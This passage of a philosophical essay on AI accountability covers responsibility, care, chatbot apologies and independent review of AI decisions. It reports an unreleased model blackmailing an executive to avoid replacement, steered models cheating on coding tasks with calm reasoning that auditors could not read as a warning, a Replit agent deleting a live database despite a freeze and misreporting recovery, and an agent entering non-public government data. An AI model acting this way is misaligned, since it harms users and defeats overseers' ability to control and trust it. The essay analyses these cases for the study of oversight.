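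The comparison supports Vallor and Vierkant's view that ignorance isn't the main problem. It also shows that the responsibility gap can close without any change to the machine, provided one person clearly has the job of answering for it. Vallor and Vierkant accept that corporations have long posed the same problem, but they think AI makes it worse by breaking up decisions that used to belong to one person. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites several writers who doubt that there is a gap, including List, who thinks AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do.

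### Blaming a psychopath

People with psychopathy are the hard case for any theory that makes care a condition of accountability, because they can plan, weigh reasons and know that they are hurting someone. The philosophers in this debate mostly discuss an idealised psychopath, who is broadly rational but can't see another person's pain as a reason to stop. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* notes that real psychopathy is a matter of degree.

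*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns what an act reveals about someone's character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the person's judgement about the reasons for and against the act. Accountability concerns the person's regard for others, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger. Shoemaker's sense of "accountability" is narrower than Bovens's because it determines who is a proper target of anger, while Bovens's determines who must explain themselves to a forum.

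According to Talbert's review, Shoemaker thinks regard for others requires empathy. An angry person demands that the wrongdoer take up the victim's point of view, so the anger is fitting only if the wrongdoer can understand the demand and comply with it. A psychopath can't, so Shoemaker holds that this kind of anger at him has no communicative point, though we may still despise him for his cruelty.

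Talbert disagrees in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021). He imagines two people who knowingly injure you to get something they want. Neither stops to ask whether this is justified, and both act on the judgement that your injury is no reason to hold back. One could have seen that it was wrong, but the other, a psychopath, could not. Talbert asks why an ability the first person never used should make only that person a proper target of resentment.

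Talbert is replying to Dana Nelkin, who argues that a psychopath fails to show respect but doesn't show disrespect, because disrespect requires some grasp of what one is rejecting. She borrows Gary Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature that can judge only whether things taste good and how to get them. If it eats you, it has acted as though your death didn't matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. Talbert answers that psychopaths are much less alien than Psychlops. They live among other people as colleagues or relatives, weigh many kinds of reasons, and can set themselves against someone's interests because they are that person's interests. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, is closer to Nelkin, arguing that even when psychopaths understand what morality requires, their actions lack the content that full blame needs.

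Talbert is persuasive about the moment of the injury, but the ordinary wrongdoer's unused ability matters afterwards. If the victim explains what she suffered, she may get through to him, whereas a psychopath will at best learn that she is angry.

*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* reports that psychopaths make up less than one per cent of the population but a disproportionately large share of prisoners. Courts evidently can question, judge and punish people who have very little empathy, even while the philosophical question remains unsettled. That doesn't prove the punishments are deserved, but it shows that accountability in Bovens's sense can be applied to an actor that lacks felt care, and perhaps to one that lacks steady care too.

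### Care that comes from training

Suppose the benefit office's agent correctly predicts that a refusal will leave the woman unable to pay her rent, so it searches longer for her form. It does this only because its developer rewarded such behaviour in training.

Nelkin describes a similar figure, whom Talbert calls the "pro-social psychopath". This man enjoys seeing other people have a good time and likes to cause it, but he doesn't regard their interests as reasons. Nelkin says he isn't kind, because he does nothing for anyone's sake. Talbert thinks he is at least amiable, and that something like gratitude would be fitting. We still appreciate a stranger's favour when the stranger says it was a pleasure.

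For Shoemaker, the agent's status would depend on which form of empathy it has. Talbert reports that Shoemaker defines empathy as coming either to see facts about another person's viewpoint as reasons or to feel what that person feels. The agent can feel what the woman feels only if it has feelings. It could see facts about her viewpoint as reasons without having feelings, provided that her loss really works as a reason in its choices.

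The fact that an agent learned concern in training doesn't rule out that it cares about the people it affects, since people also learn concern from their upbringing. What the training taught matters more. Developers may have meant to teach the agent to prevent hardship but instead taught it to respond to the words that people in hardship tend to use. The office could test this by giving the agent two claims, one from a claimant who faces eviction but writes a short, calm letter, and one from a claimant who has ample savings but writes a desperate letter. If the agent searches harder for the second claimant's form, it is responding to tone.

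Shoemaker's account also requires the agent to be able to comply with the demand expressed in anger. If the woman writes to say what the refusal did to her, and the agent replies sympathetically but handles the next claim exactly as before, it has not complied in any useful sense.

On Talbert's more permissive view, the woman could fittingly feel something close to resentment if the agent generally acts by weighing reasons and treats her hardship as irrelevant, even if the agent feels nothing. The agent would have to be more like the psychopath than like Psychlops, and it does handle a far wider range of considerations than Psychlops. But Talbert also relies on the psychopath's ability to stand behind the harm he causes, which is harder to attribute to a system that might defend the opposite decision in its next conversation.

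Withholding these attitudes from people can harm them. Shoemaker (2022), in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, argues that exempting people with psychological disorders from accountability cuts them off from fellow-feeling and denies them recognition. Strawson described the alternative attitude as seeing someone as a thing to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", which is a fair description of how developers treat AI systems. But exemption harms people in the ways Shoemaker describes because they need friendship and recognition, and it does not harm AI systems unless they have similar needs.

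### Where care makes a difference

Audit and recourse work whether or not the original decision-maker cared about the claimant, and sanctions work only if the decision-maker has something to lose. Care matters more where the rules leave room for judgment. Suppose the rules let the office accept a late form if the claimant had "good cause". One official sees a hospital letter in the file and asks whether the woman was well enough to post anything. Another sees that the form is late and refuses it. Both followed the rules, so an auditor who looks only for breaches will find nothing wrong. The office could add hospital stays to a list of good causes, but nobody can list every reason in advance.

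Steady care is enough for this purpose. The woman gets the same payment whether the official feels sympathy or just reliably treats her hardship as important. Sympathy may keep people's care steady, but something else would have to do so in an AI system.

Care also matters between inspections. In the deterrence calculation, the penalty had to exceed 500 points to outweigh the 100 the agent gained by skipping a proper search. If the agent counts the claimants' losses as 60 points against refusing, its net gain falls to 40, and with the same one-in-five chance of detection, any penalty over 200 is enough. But no penalty applies to claims that no auditor will ever see, and on those the agent still comes out 40 points ahead by skipping the search. Care this weak lowers the penalty needed but doesn't replace it. The agent would search properly without supervision only if the claimants' losses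 counted for more than 100 points.

Vallor and Vierkant's patient trusts her clinician in this second way. She can't watch the clinician think, so she relies on the clinician to be careful when nobody is checking. To justify similar trust in an agent, an office could compare how thoroughly the agent searches when it expects a claim to be audited with how thoroughly it searches when it expects nobody to see the claim. The comparison would be misleading if the agent worked out that it was being tested.

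Care is of little use without the power to act on it. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. A decade ago she could have called an operations number and argued the passenger's case, but today she can often only point to an app. She may care a great deal, and the passenger's anger may hurt her, but neither gets the passenger home. An official at a benefit office would be in the same position if he had to deliver the software's refusals and could not change them.

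Records are still necessary when a decision-maker cares about the people affected. A decision-maker who cares about whoever is in front of him may favour the claimant with the most moving story, and an auditor could discover this by comparing the records of similar cases.

### Emotion-like states in a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for states that work somewhat like emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "loving".

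Some of their tests bear on whether harm to a user registers in the model. In one, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern just before the model's reply grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weakened. In another, they compared the patterns at the end of a user's message with those just before the reply. The "loving" pattern was stronger before the reply for all eight messages, including one that called the model's last answer a waste of time.

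To test whether the patterns cause responses or only accompany them, the researchers also strengthened patterns artificially, which they call steering. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and scored each activity by how often the model preferred it. Scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Steering with the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303.

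Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes more serious effects. An early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Moderate "anger" also led to more blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

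When the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, "desperate" steering made it cheat more often. Sometimes its text stayed composed and methodical, so an auditor who read only the model's written reasoning would have seen no sign of the pattern that made cheating more likely. The same pattern also became active when the model noticed that it was running through its token budget, the amount of text it could still process. A benefit office that gave its agent too small a token budget for each claim might therefore get more careless refusals, in calmly worded letters.

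The blackmail results concern stakes more than care, because the threat was to the model itself and the harm to the executive often didn't stop the blackmail. The Tylenol and "loving" results are closer to care, and together with the steering results they make weak care plausible, but they don't establish steady care. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, such as a character's emotions when the model is writing a story. The model can look back at patterns from earlier in a conversation, but the researchers found no lasting emotional state in its neural activity. A more direct test of care would make the model choose between closing more claims and sparing a claimant some loss, and measure how many closures it gave up.

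*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that these states don't work enough like human emotions. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the patterns in Claude are consistent and discrete. Human emotions also reorganise a person's attention, speed of decision and motivation, and the paper argues that Claude's patterns adjust its output without doing this. The objection matters for accountability when the missing effects would have protected someone. For example, a clinician's worry doesn't help the patient if it changes only her tone of voice and doesn't make her reread the chart. But in some runs of the cheating experiment, the patterns changed what the model did without changing its tone, which counts against the idea that they affect only tone.

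Sofroniew and colleagues say that none of this settles whether the model feels anything. The researchers derived the patterns from stories about fictional people, and they become active for a character's emotions as well as the assistant's. If an active pattern were enough for feeling, the model would feel the terror of every frightened character it read about. But human feelings also depend on patterns of neural activity, so finding a mechanism behind the model's behaviour does not prove that it feels nothing.

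## Apology

Suppose a tribunal has overturned the refusal and the benefit office has paid the woman her arrears. For all she knows, the office still thinks it was right and paid only because it had to. If it apologized, the office would tell her, not just the tribunal, that it had been wrong. It would admit what happened, accept the blame and promise to handle later claims differently.

In Bovens's terms, someone who apologises gives an account and accepts the forum's judgement at the same time. Here the forum is the injured person, who can question the apology or refuse it. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by machines, says that an apology can comfort the victim, reaffirm the standard that the offender broke, and show the victim what the offender knows and intends. According to the review, a machine that apologises must trace the harm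 to its own behaviour, explain why it behaved that way, and behave differently afterwards. Unless somebody complains, it must also notice that something went wrong.

None of these capacities is a feeling. But many people think an apology without sorrow is a sham, and chatbots produce fluent apologies for almost anything.

### Smith's twelve features

The philosopher Nick Smith set a high standard for apologies in his 2008 book *I Was Wrong*. He listed twelve features of the weightiest kind, which he called a categorical apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) use his list to judge the apologies that chatbots produce.

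In one example from October 2024, a user opened a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer it had given a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and understood how frustrating such a loss can be. It asked what the topic was so that it could give correct information this time, and said it wanted to help put things right.

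Magnus and colleagues judge Copilot's reply only on the twelfth feature. They discuss the fifth, sixth and tenth in relation to better future chatbots. The other verdicts below are based on the wording of the exchange.

| Feature | Copilot's reply | Could a system have it without feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledges the facts | Partly: it repeats the user's story but cites no record of the earlier answer | Yes, if it has the log |
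| 2. Accepts responsibility | No: it never says that its own answer was wrong | Yes, if accepting blame means taking on the duties that follow |
| 3. Comes from the party to blame | Doubtful: the earlier conversation is over, and Microsoft runs the service | Yes: this depends on identity and on who answers for the system |
| 4. Names the harms, including the serious ones | Mostly: it mentions the lost money and the frustration | Yes |
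| 5. Identifies the moral principle at stake | No | Yes: Magnus and colleagues think chatbots may learn to do this reliably |
| 6. Shares that principle with the victim | No sign of it | Disputed: yes, if consistently acting on the principle is enough |
| 7. Recognises the victim as a moral agent | Partly: it is polite and asks for details | Disputed: yes, if treating the victim's objections as reasons is enough |
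| 8. Regrets the act unconditionally | No: it regrets the loss, not anything it did | In part: it can stop endorsing the act, but regret as an emotion needs feeling |
| 9. Reaches the victim | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Commits to reform and redress | Barely: it offers a better answer, but no refund and no promise about later conduct | Yes, if it persists and someone will pay |
| 11. Has sincere intentions | No evidence | Disputed: yes, if intentions are states that guide conduct |
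| 12. Has fitting emotions, such as guilt | No: Magnus and colleagues find only words | No, unless emotion-like states count |

The reply fully meets only one of the twelve. Magnus and colleagues say that even a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold meets two, since it acknowledges the delay and reaches the caller. The opening of Copilot's reply may not be an apology. Harland and colleagues point out that people also say "sorry" to offer condolences, and a friend who had nothing to do with the lost $130 could have written Copilot's first two sentences.

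But most of what the reply lacks doesn't depend on feeling. With access to the earlier conversation, Copilot could have quoted its answer, said which part was wrong and passed the complaint to a Microsoft employee with the authority to refund the money. That would have improved the reply's score on the first four features and the tenth.

Smith treats the list as an ideal to measure apologies against, not a set of necessary conditions, so a low score doesn't settle whether a chatbot can apologise. Magnus and colleagues accept this, and they need other arguments to show that chatbots cannot apologise at all, beyond the level of a recorded message.

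### Saying sorry as an act

Many philosophers hold that a speaker who sincerely asserts something must believe it and intend to communicate it. If chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, they can't assert anything, and presumably can't apologise either. Magnus and colleagues are inclined to agree, but they know this is disputed. Williams and Bayne, for example, think advanced chatbots probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs. So Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots could not apologise even if they could make assertions.

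An apology is a performative, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that does something instead of describing something. An umpire can put a player out by calling "out", but a spectator who shouts the same word changes nothing because the spectator has no standing to make the call. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with beliefs could still lack the agency and social standing that an apology requires.

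But people can give standing to things that have no beliefs. A ticket machine can commit a railway to carrying a passenger. Microsoft could authorise Copilot to accept blame for wrong answers and offer refunds, and the words "I was wrong, and you will get your money back" would then change what the user could claim. Magnus and colleagues might reply that this would be Microsoft's apology, with Copilot as the messenger. That is probably right, but then the performative argument shows whose apology it is, not that a chatbot's words can never deliver one.

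Magnus and colleagues also argue that an apology requires first-person attitudes. The offender has to think "I did this", but a chatbot uses the word "I" only because its training text is full of it. Hearing someone else say "I am angry" doesn't make you believe that you are angry, and copying first-person sentences doesn't produce first-person beliefs either. This worry applies to one of their examples, in which a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man and it oddly blamed "a subconscious bias on my part".

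One can test for first-person attitudes in a functional sense. Suppose several agents at the benefit office share a log, and an auditor writes in it that agent 4 has been skipping searches. Agent 4 has a reason to change its own behaviour only if it registers that it is agent 4. Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread" suggests that some models can partly distinguish their own output from words someone else put there. This ability is more than repeating other people's sentences, but it is a small part of what a person understands when she says that something was her fault.

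### Why pretending doesn't help

Perhaps users could treat a chatbot's words as an apology without believing that they are one. The philosopher Fintan Mallory defends a similar view about assertions. He argues that users make believe that the chatbot is telling them things, and that this is useful because the things may be true.

Magnus and colleagues think that pretending works for a chatbot's assertions but not for its apologies, and they explain why with a distinction from Kendall Walton. A child who climbs onto the couch to play firefighter cares about the imaginary fire engine, and a bathtub would do just as well as the couch. When a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you both care about finding a real part of the sky, not about the imaginary hunter. Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions is like using Orion, since it directs the user to claims about the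 world. Pretending that it apologises is more like playing firefighter, because the user only imagines things about the chatbot.

They allow an exception. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, and did not apologise when it had made none, users could learn something about the world from its apologies. This concession matters a great deal because it turns a philosophical objection into something one can measure.

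Suppose that half of all complaints to a chatbot are justified, and that it apologises for 95 per cent of the justified ones and 90 per cent of the unjustified ones. An apology is then almost no evidence that a complaint is justified, because only 51 per cent of the complaints that get an apology are. If the chatbot apologised for 5 per cent of the unjustified complaints instead, the figure would be 95 per cent. Copilot apologised for an answer that it apparently could not see, so its apology was no evidence that the answer had been wrong.

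### Promises and memory

The remaining argument is about moral agency. For Magnus and colleagues, apologies are a tool for repairing relationships. A victim who accepts one treats the offender as someone who can make a credible commitment, and each has to recognise the other as a moral agent. Smith imagines apologising to his dog for neglecting it and thinks this could mean a good deal to him, but a dog can't apologise to Smith. Magnus and colleagues hold that a chatbot can't apologise either, because it can't make plans or cultivate long-term relationships. They point out that many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes the window. Better versions can draw on earlier conversations, but the free ones could not, and users may turn memory off for privacy.

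Only some AI systems work this way. The benefit office's agent has a memory that carries over from one claim to the next. Suppose it apologises to the woman in October and writes a note to search for misfiled forms whenever a claimant says she sent a form. In November it reads the note, searches, and finds another claimant's form filed under the wrong number.

Magnus and colleagues write that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement doesn't show that the apology expressed a change of heart or a decision. That is true of a chatbot that improves because its developer releases an update. But an investigator could delete the agent's note and rerun the November claim. If the agent then didn't search, the commitment it recorded with its apology must have caused it to search before, and in functional terms a decision affects behaviour in this way. The test wouldn't show a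 change of heart if that has to be felt.

Harland and colleagues' experimental system from 2023 connected apology and reform more directly. It traced a bad result to the behaviour that preceded it and increased the penalty on that behaviour, which made the system less likely to repeat it. They tested it only on simulated users, and when a user's requirements were too complicated, it could get stuck repeating the same apology.

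Even with memory, an agent's promise is less secure than a good person's. Smith expects the offender to resist temptation for the rest of her life, whereas rewards for closing claims quickly may lead the agent to disregard its note. An operator can also delete the note, and a new model may give it less weight. People break promises too, but nobody else can remove a promise from a person's mind. The woman would therefore need the office to back the agent's promise, for example by protecting the note and checking that later searches take place.

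The lack of a lasting relationship seems less important. A cyclist who knocks the shopping out of a stranger's hands can apologise sincerely even if they never meet again. The cyclist only has to be able to ride more carefully afterwards, and an agent with a protected memory can do something comparable.

### Three cases

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. According to Fortune, the agent wrote that this was "a catastrophic failure on my part" and that it had panicked. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Like the PocketOS confession, the agent's statement readily accepted blame but was unreliable about the facts.

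Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a planning-only mode for the agent. His posts, as quoted by Fortune, contain no apology. Even so, Masad offered Lemkin changes to the product, which the agent had no authority to make. A fuller apology would have combined these reforms with an admission of responsibility and an accurate account of whether the data was recoverable.

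The Grok case shows what can go wrong when an apology comes only from the machine. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. The image was public because Grok posts its output directly to the social network X, as *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* explains. When a user then asked for an apology, Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the incident and that xAI was reviewing the matter to prevent a repetition. But xAI itself had said nothing for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026).

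Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticises Reuters, CNBC and other outlets for reporting that Grok had apologised and was fixing its safeguards. Grok also produced a defiant non-apology when a prompt called for one, so its regret depended on the prompt and committed nobody to anything. The apology was also misleading because readers could mistake the sentence about a review for a company statement. When X's safety team finally responded, it blamed the users who had written the prompts and threatened to suspend them. The team did not apologise for how Grok worked, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

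In July 2025, xAI apologised after Grok posted antisemitic messages. It explained that outdated code had left the chatbot susceptible to extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that it had removed the code and would publish Grok's new instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and notes that xAI still disclosed little about Grok's training data. But xAI did publish the instructions, so outsiders could check one part of the promised reform.

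On 6 October 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. An OpenAI agent had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. The committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter, which he said was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

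Kwon's apology has more of Smith's features than the statements from Replit's agent or Grok. He accepted blame on OpenAI's behalf, in front of representatives of the people affected, and described reforms that others could check. He said OpenAI would report breaches immediately, even with only partial information, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It was also now monitoring models in real time during training, which had enabled it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That incident is evidence that OpenAI had begun to keep its promise to report breaches quickly, but also that its agents were still getting into systems they should have stayed out of.

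Smith's fourth feature rules out apologising for a small wrong in place of a large one. Much of the regret Kwon expressed was about the late notice, which is easier to put right than the breach, but he also said that the breach should not have happened. The committee could press him on either point, but it could not question OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear.

### How people respond

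Harland and colleagues reviewed 85 works from 2020 to 2023, of which 66 reported experiments with people, and found mixed results. In two studies, adding "sorry" to an error message increased users' trust. In another, a robot moved suddenly and collided with the person working beside it. When the robot apologised, people recovered faster and showed less stress the next time it made a sudden movement. But in other experiments, an apology did no better than a denial of responsibility, and in one, a chatbot's apology put people off because it seemed unnatural.

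The newer experiments test smaller differences between apologies. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people pairs of chatbot apologies and asked them to choose one from each pair. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one described the mistake's effect on the user. After each apology, the chatbot corrected the mistake in the same way.

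Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and ranked rote ones last, but their ranking depended on the mistake. In one scenario, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who had said she liked problem-solving and teamwork. Participants preferred the empathic apology in this case, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned stereotypes in the training data, was an excuse. When the chatbot had invented a citation, they had no significant preference.

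Participants gave chatbots an average of only 2.5 out of 7 for control over their actions and responsibility for them. Those who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, so people can evidently like sympathetic wording without believing the chatbot feels sympathy. We can learn little from these choices about what happens after a mistake that nobody fixes, because every apology came with a successful correction and participants only imagined being the user.

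Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also worked on this experiment, where they treated chatbot output as "quasi-apologies". This doesn't contradict their philosophical paper, in which they ask whether imagining that a chatbot is apologising does the user any good. To study people's reactions, they only needed participants who could imagine it.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew corrected itself for a third of them, and the others got the correction from a web page or an "expert" chatbot. All three methods reduced the false belief about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert. Sen and Lee conclude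 that self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. However, the study had no comparison group in which Drew made no error, so the ratings show only that self-correction did better than the alternatives. The study also varied only who made the correction and did not test whether an apology helped.

Apologies become less effective when failures are repeated. Harland and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot made three mistakes in ten attempts. Apologies, explanations and promises reduced the loss of trust, but nothing restored trust to its original level. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarizes the research similarly, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that fails after a simpler attempt at repair. Harland and colleagues found no study with human participants that directly tested whether following through on an apology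 makes a difference. However, Sen and Lee cite work on robots in which visible improvement raised trust above its starting level, which suggests that following through makes a large difference.

Researchers disagree about which explanations work best. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that robots regained more trust by taking the blame than by denying it, while *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which blaming outside circumstances worked best. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study that may reconcile the two, in which humanlike agents did better by blaming themselves and machinelike ones by blaming their surroundings. None of these comparisons took into account which explanation was true. A company that chose its chatbot's apologies by their effect on trust could therefore give a false account of what went wrong.

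For accountability, it isn't clear that an apology should restore trust. Harland and colleagues warn that a soothing apology can lead people to rely on a system that will fail again. In one study they describe, users saw more integrity in a system that warned its performance would get worse than in one that promised to improve, though both performed equally well. Most users who read the warnings still expected the system to improve.

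### Companies don't feel sorry either

OpenAI is a company and has no feelings, just as chatbots are usually thought to have none. Kwon may have felt ashamed, but he was speaking for the company, and the committee could judge the apology without knowing how he felt. If an apology without feeling is worthless, so is every apology from a company, ministry or benefit office.

A defender of Magnus and colleagues could answer that a company is made up of people, who can feel sorry and share moral principles with the victim. That is true, but their feelings needn't match the company's apology. The employees who caused the harm may have left, and the lawyer who drafted the apology may not feel sorry.

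The defender could instead accept the conclusion and say that most corporate apologies are close to worthless. Magnus and colleagues' example of a weightless apology is the bank's recorded message. But the bank could send a letter in which it admits that it charged a customer twice, refunds the money and explains how it has changed its procedure. The bank feels nothing in either case, yet the letter is a much better apology because it gets the facts right, comes from the party that can pay, and changes what happens next.

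Copilot's reply to the user who lost $130 was poor for similar reasons. A company has money, the power to change its procedures and a legal existence that outlasts its staff, and Copilot had none of these. So the comparison with companies removes one objection to machine apologies, but it doesn't make the existing ones good.

Some victims want more than a company can give. The woman whose claim was refused may be satisfied with the reason, the back payments and a better search procedure. A father whose child died because of a hospital's mistake may want somebody to be sorry, and a letter from the hospital, however accurate, may only make him angrier. The hospital can't be sorry, but it can ask the doctor who made the mistake to meet him. If a diagnostic system made the mistake by itself, there may be nobody for him to meet.

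## Independent review

The tribunal could overturn the benefit office's refusal because the office hadn't chosen the tribunal's members, and they lost nothing by ruling against the office. The members also noticed that the woman's form had gone missing, which the office had missed. These are three separate kinds of independence, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

A reviewer is independent of the office's power if the office can't choose it, limit what it sees, suppress its findings or punish it for them. It is independent of the office's interests if it gains nothing when the office wins. It is independent of the office's errors if it is no more likely to be wrong on cases the office got wrong than on other cases.

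A retired judge with a secure pension and no ties to the office would be independent of its power and interests. But if she used the same outdated handbook as the office, she would approve many of its mistakes. A claimant's lawyer wants to find a fault and may be good at it, but he sees only the papers that the office discloses.

An AI system runs on somebody's computers and follows somebody's instructions, and whoever controls those can influence its reviews without bribing it. It may therefore not be an independent reviewer, even if sceptics are right that it has nothing to lose and so nobody can bribe or threaten it.

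### Four ways to check an agent

If the office wants its agent's refusals checked before they go out, it could use a second copy of the agent's model, a model from a rival company, one of its own officials, or an outside auditor.

| Reviewer | Independent of the office's power? | Independent of its interests? | Independent of the agent's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the model | No: the office instructs it and can switch it off | Doubtful: it may share the agent's goals | Hardly: it has the same weights |
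| Rival company's model | Partly: another company makes it, but the office supplies the file and the instructions | Mostly: its maker doesn't gain from approving the refusals | Partly: the two models may have learned from similar data |
| In-house official | Weakly: the office controls her pay and promotion, unless the law protects her post | Weakly: she may share the office's targets | Yes, if she judges the file before she sees the agent's reasons |
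| Outside auditor | Depends on who appoints the auditor and controls access | Depends on who pays and who offers the next job | Yes, unless the auditor relies on the same records or software |

A rival company can also have a reason to look hard for faults. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* describes how, in August 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned with their developers' intentions as its own models were, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed the right instructions well when instructions conflicted, but were less good at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training.

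Neither company used its report simply to attack a competitor. That may show fairness, but each also knew that its own models were the subject of the other's forthcoming report, and both benefit if the public trusts the industry. Rivals that can retaliate won't necessarily review each other severely.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the agent's faulty refusals. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of those refusals (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

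Two reviewers together miss more faults when their errors are correlated than when they are independent. If both have the same miss rate *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share of faults that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.6, the share is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent. Out of 1,000 faulty refusals, the first reviewer misses 100. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, but the correlated one catches only 36.

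A correlation of 0.6 has the same effect as a second reviewer who copies the first one's verdict on a random 60 per cent of cases and judges the rest herself. A third and a fourth reviewer who copied the same verdict on the same cases would add almost nothing. Three reviewers, including the first, would together miss 6.04 per cent of the faults, and adding more could not bring this below 6 per cent.

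So a weaker reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one. An official who misses 30 per cent of faults, independently of the software, would cut the joint miss rate to 3 per cent. Even if she missed 60 per cent, the joint rate would be 6 per cent, slightly better than with the correlated reviewer who misses only 10 per cent. But she might raise more false alarms, and she would certainly read more slowly.

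### How alike are models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

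When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

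The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is different from the correlation of 0.6 in the calculation above, because that calculation also depends on how often both are wrong. Two reviewers might rarely fail on the same case but give the same wrong answer whenever they do.

In another part of the study, which is closer to the calculation, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and treated the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about .65. But fit is a matter of judgement, and if the human gave an odd rating, every model that disagreed would appear to have made the same mistake, which probably raises the correlation.

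Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Similarly, a claimant who took her refusal to one AI reviewer after another could be rejected each time for the same reason.

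Shared mistakes also distort the scores that models give each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. An AI reviewer less accurate than the benefit office's agent might therefore object to some of the agent's correct decisions.

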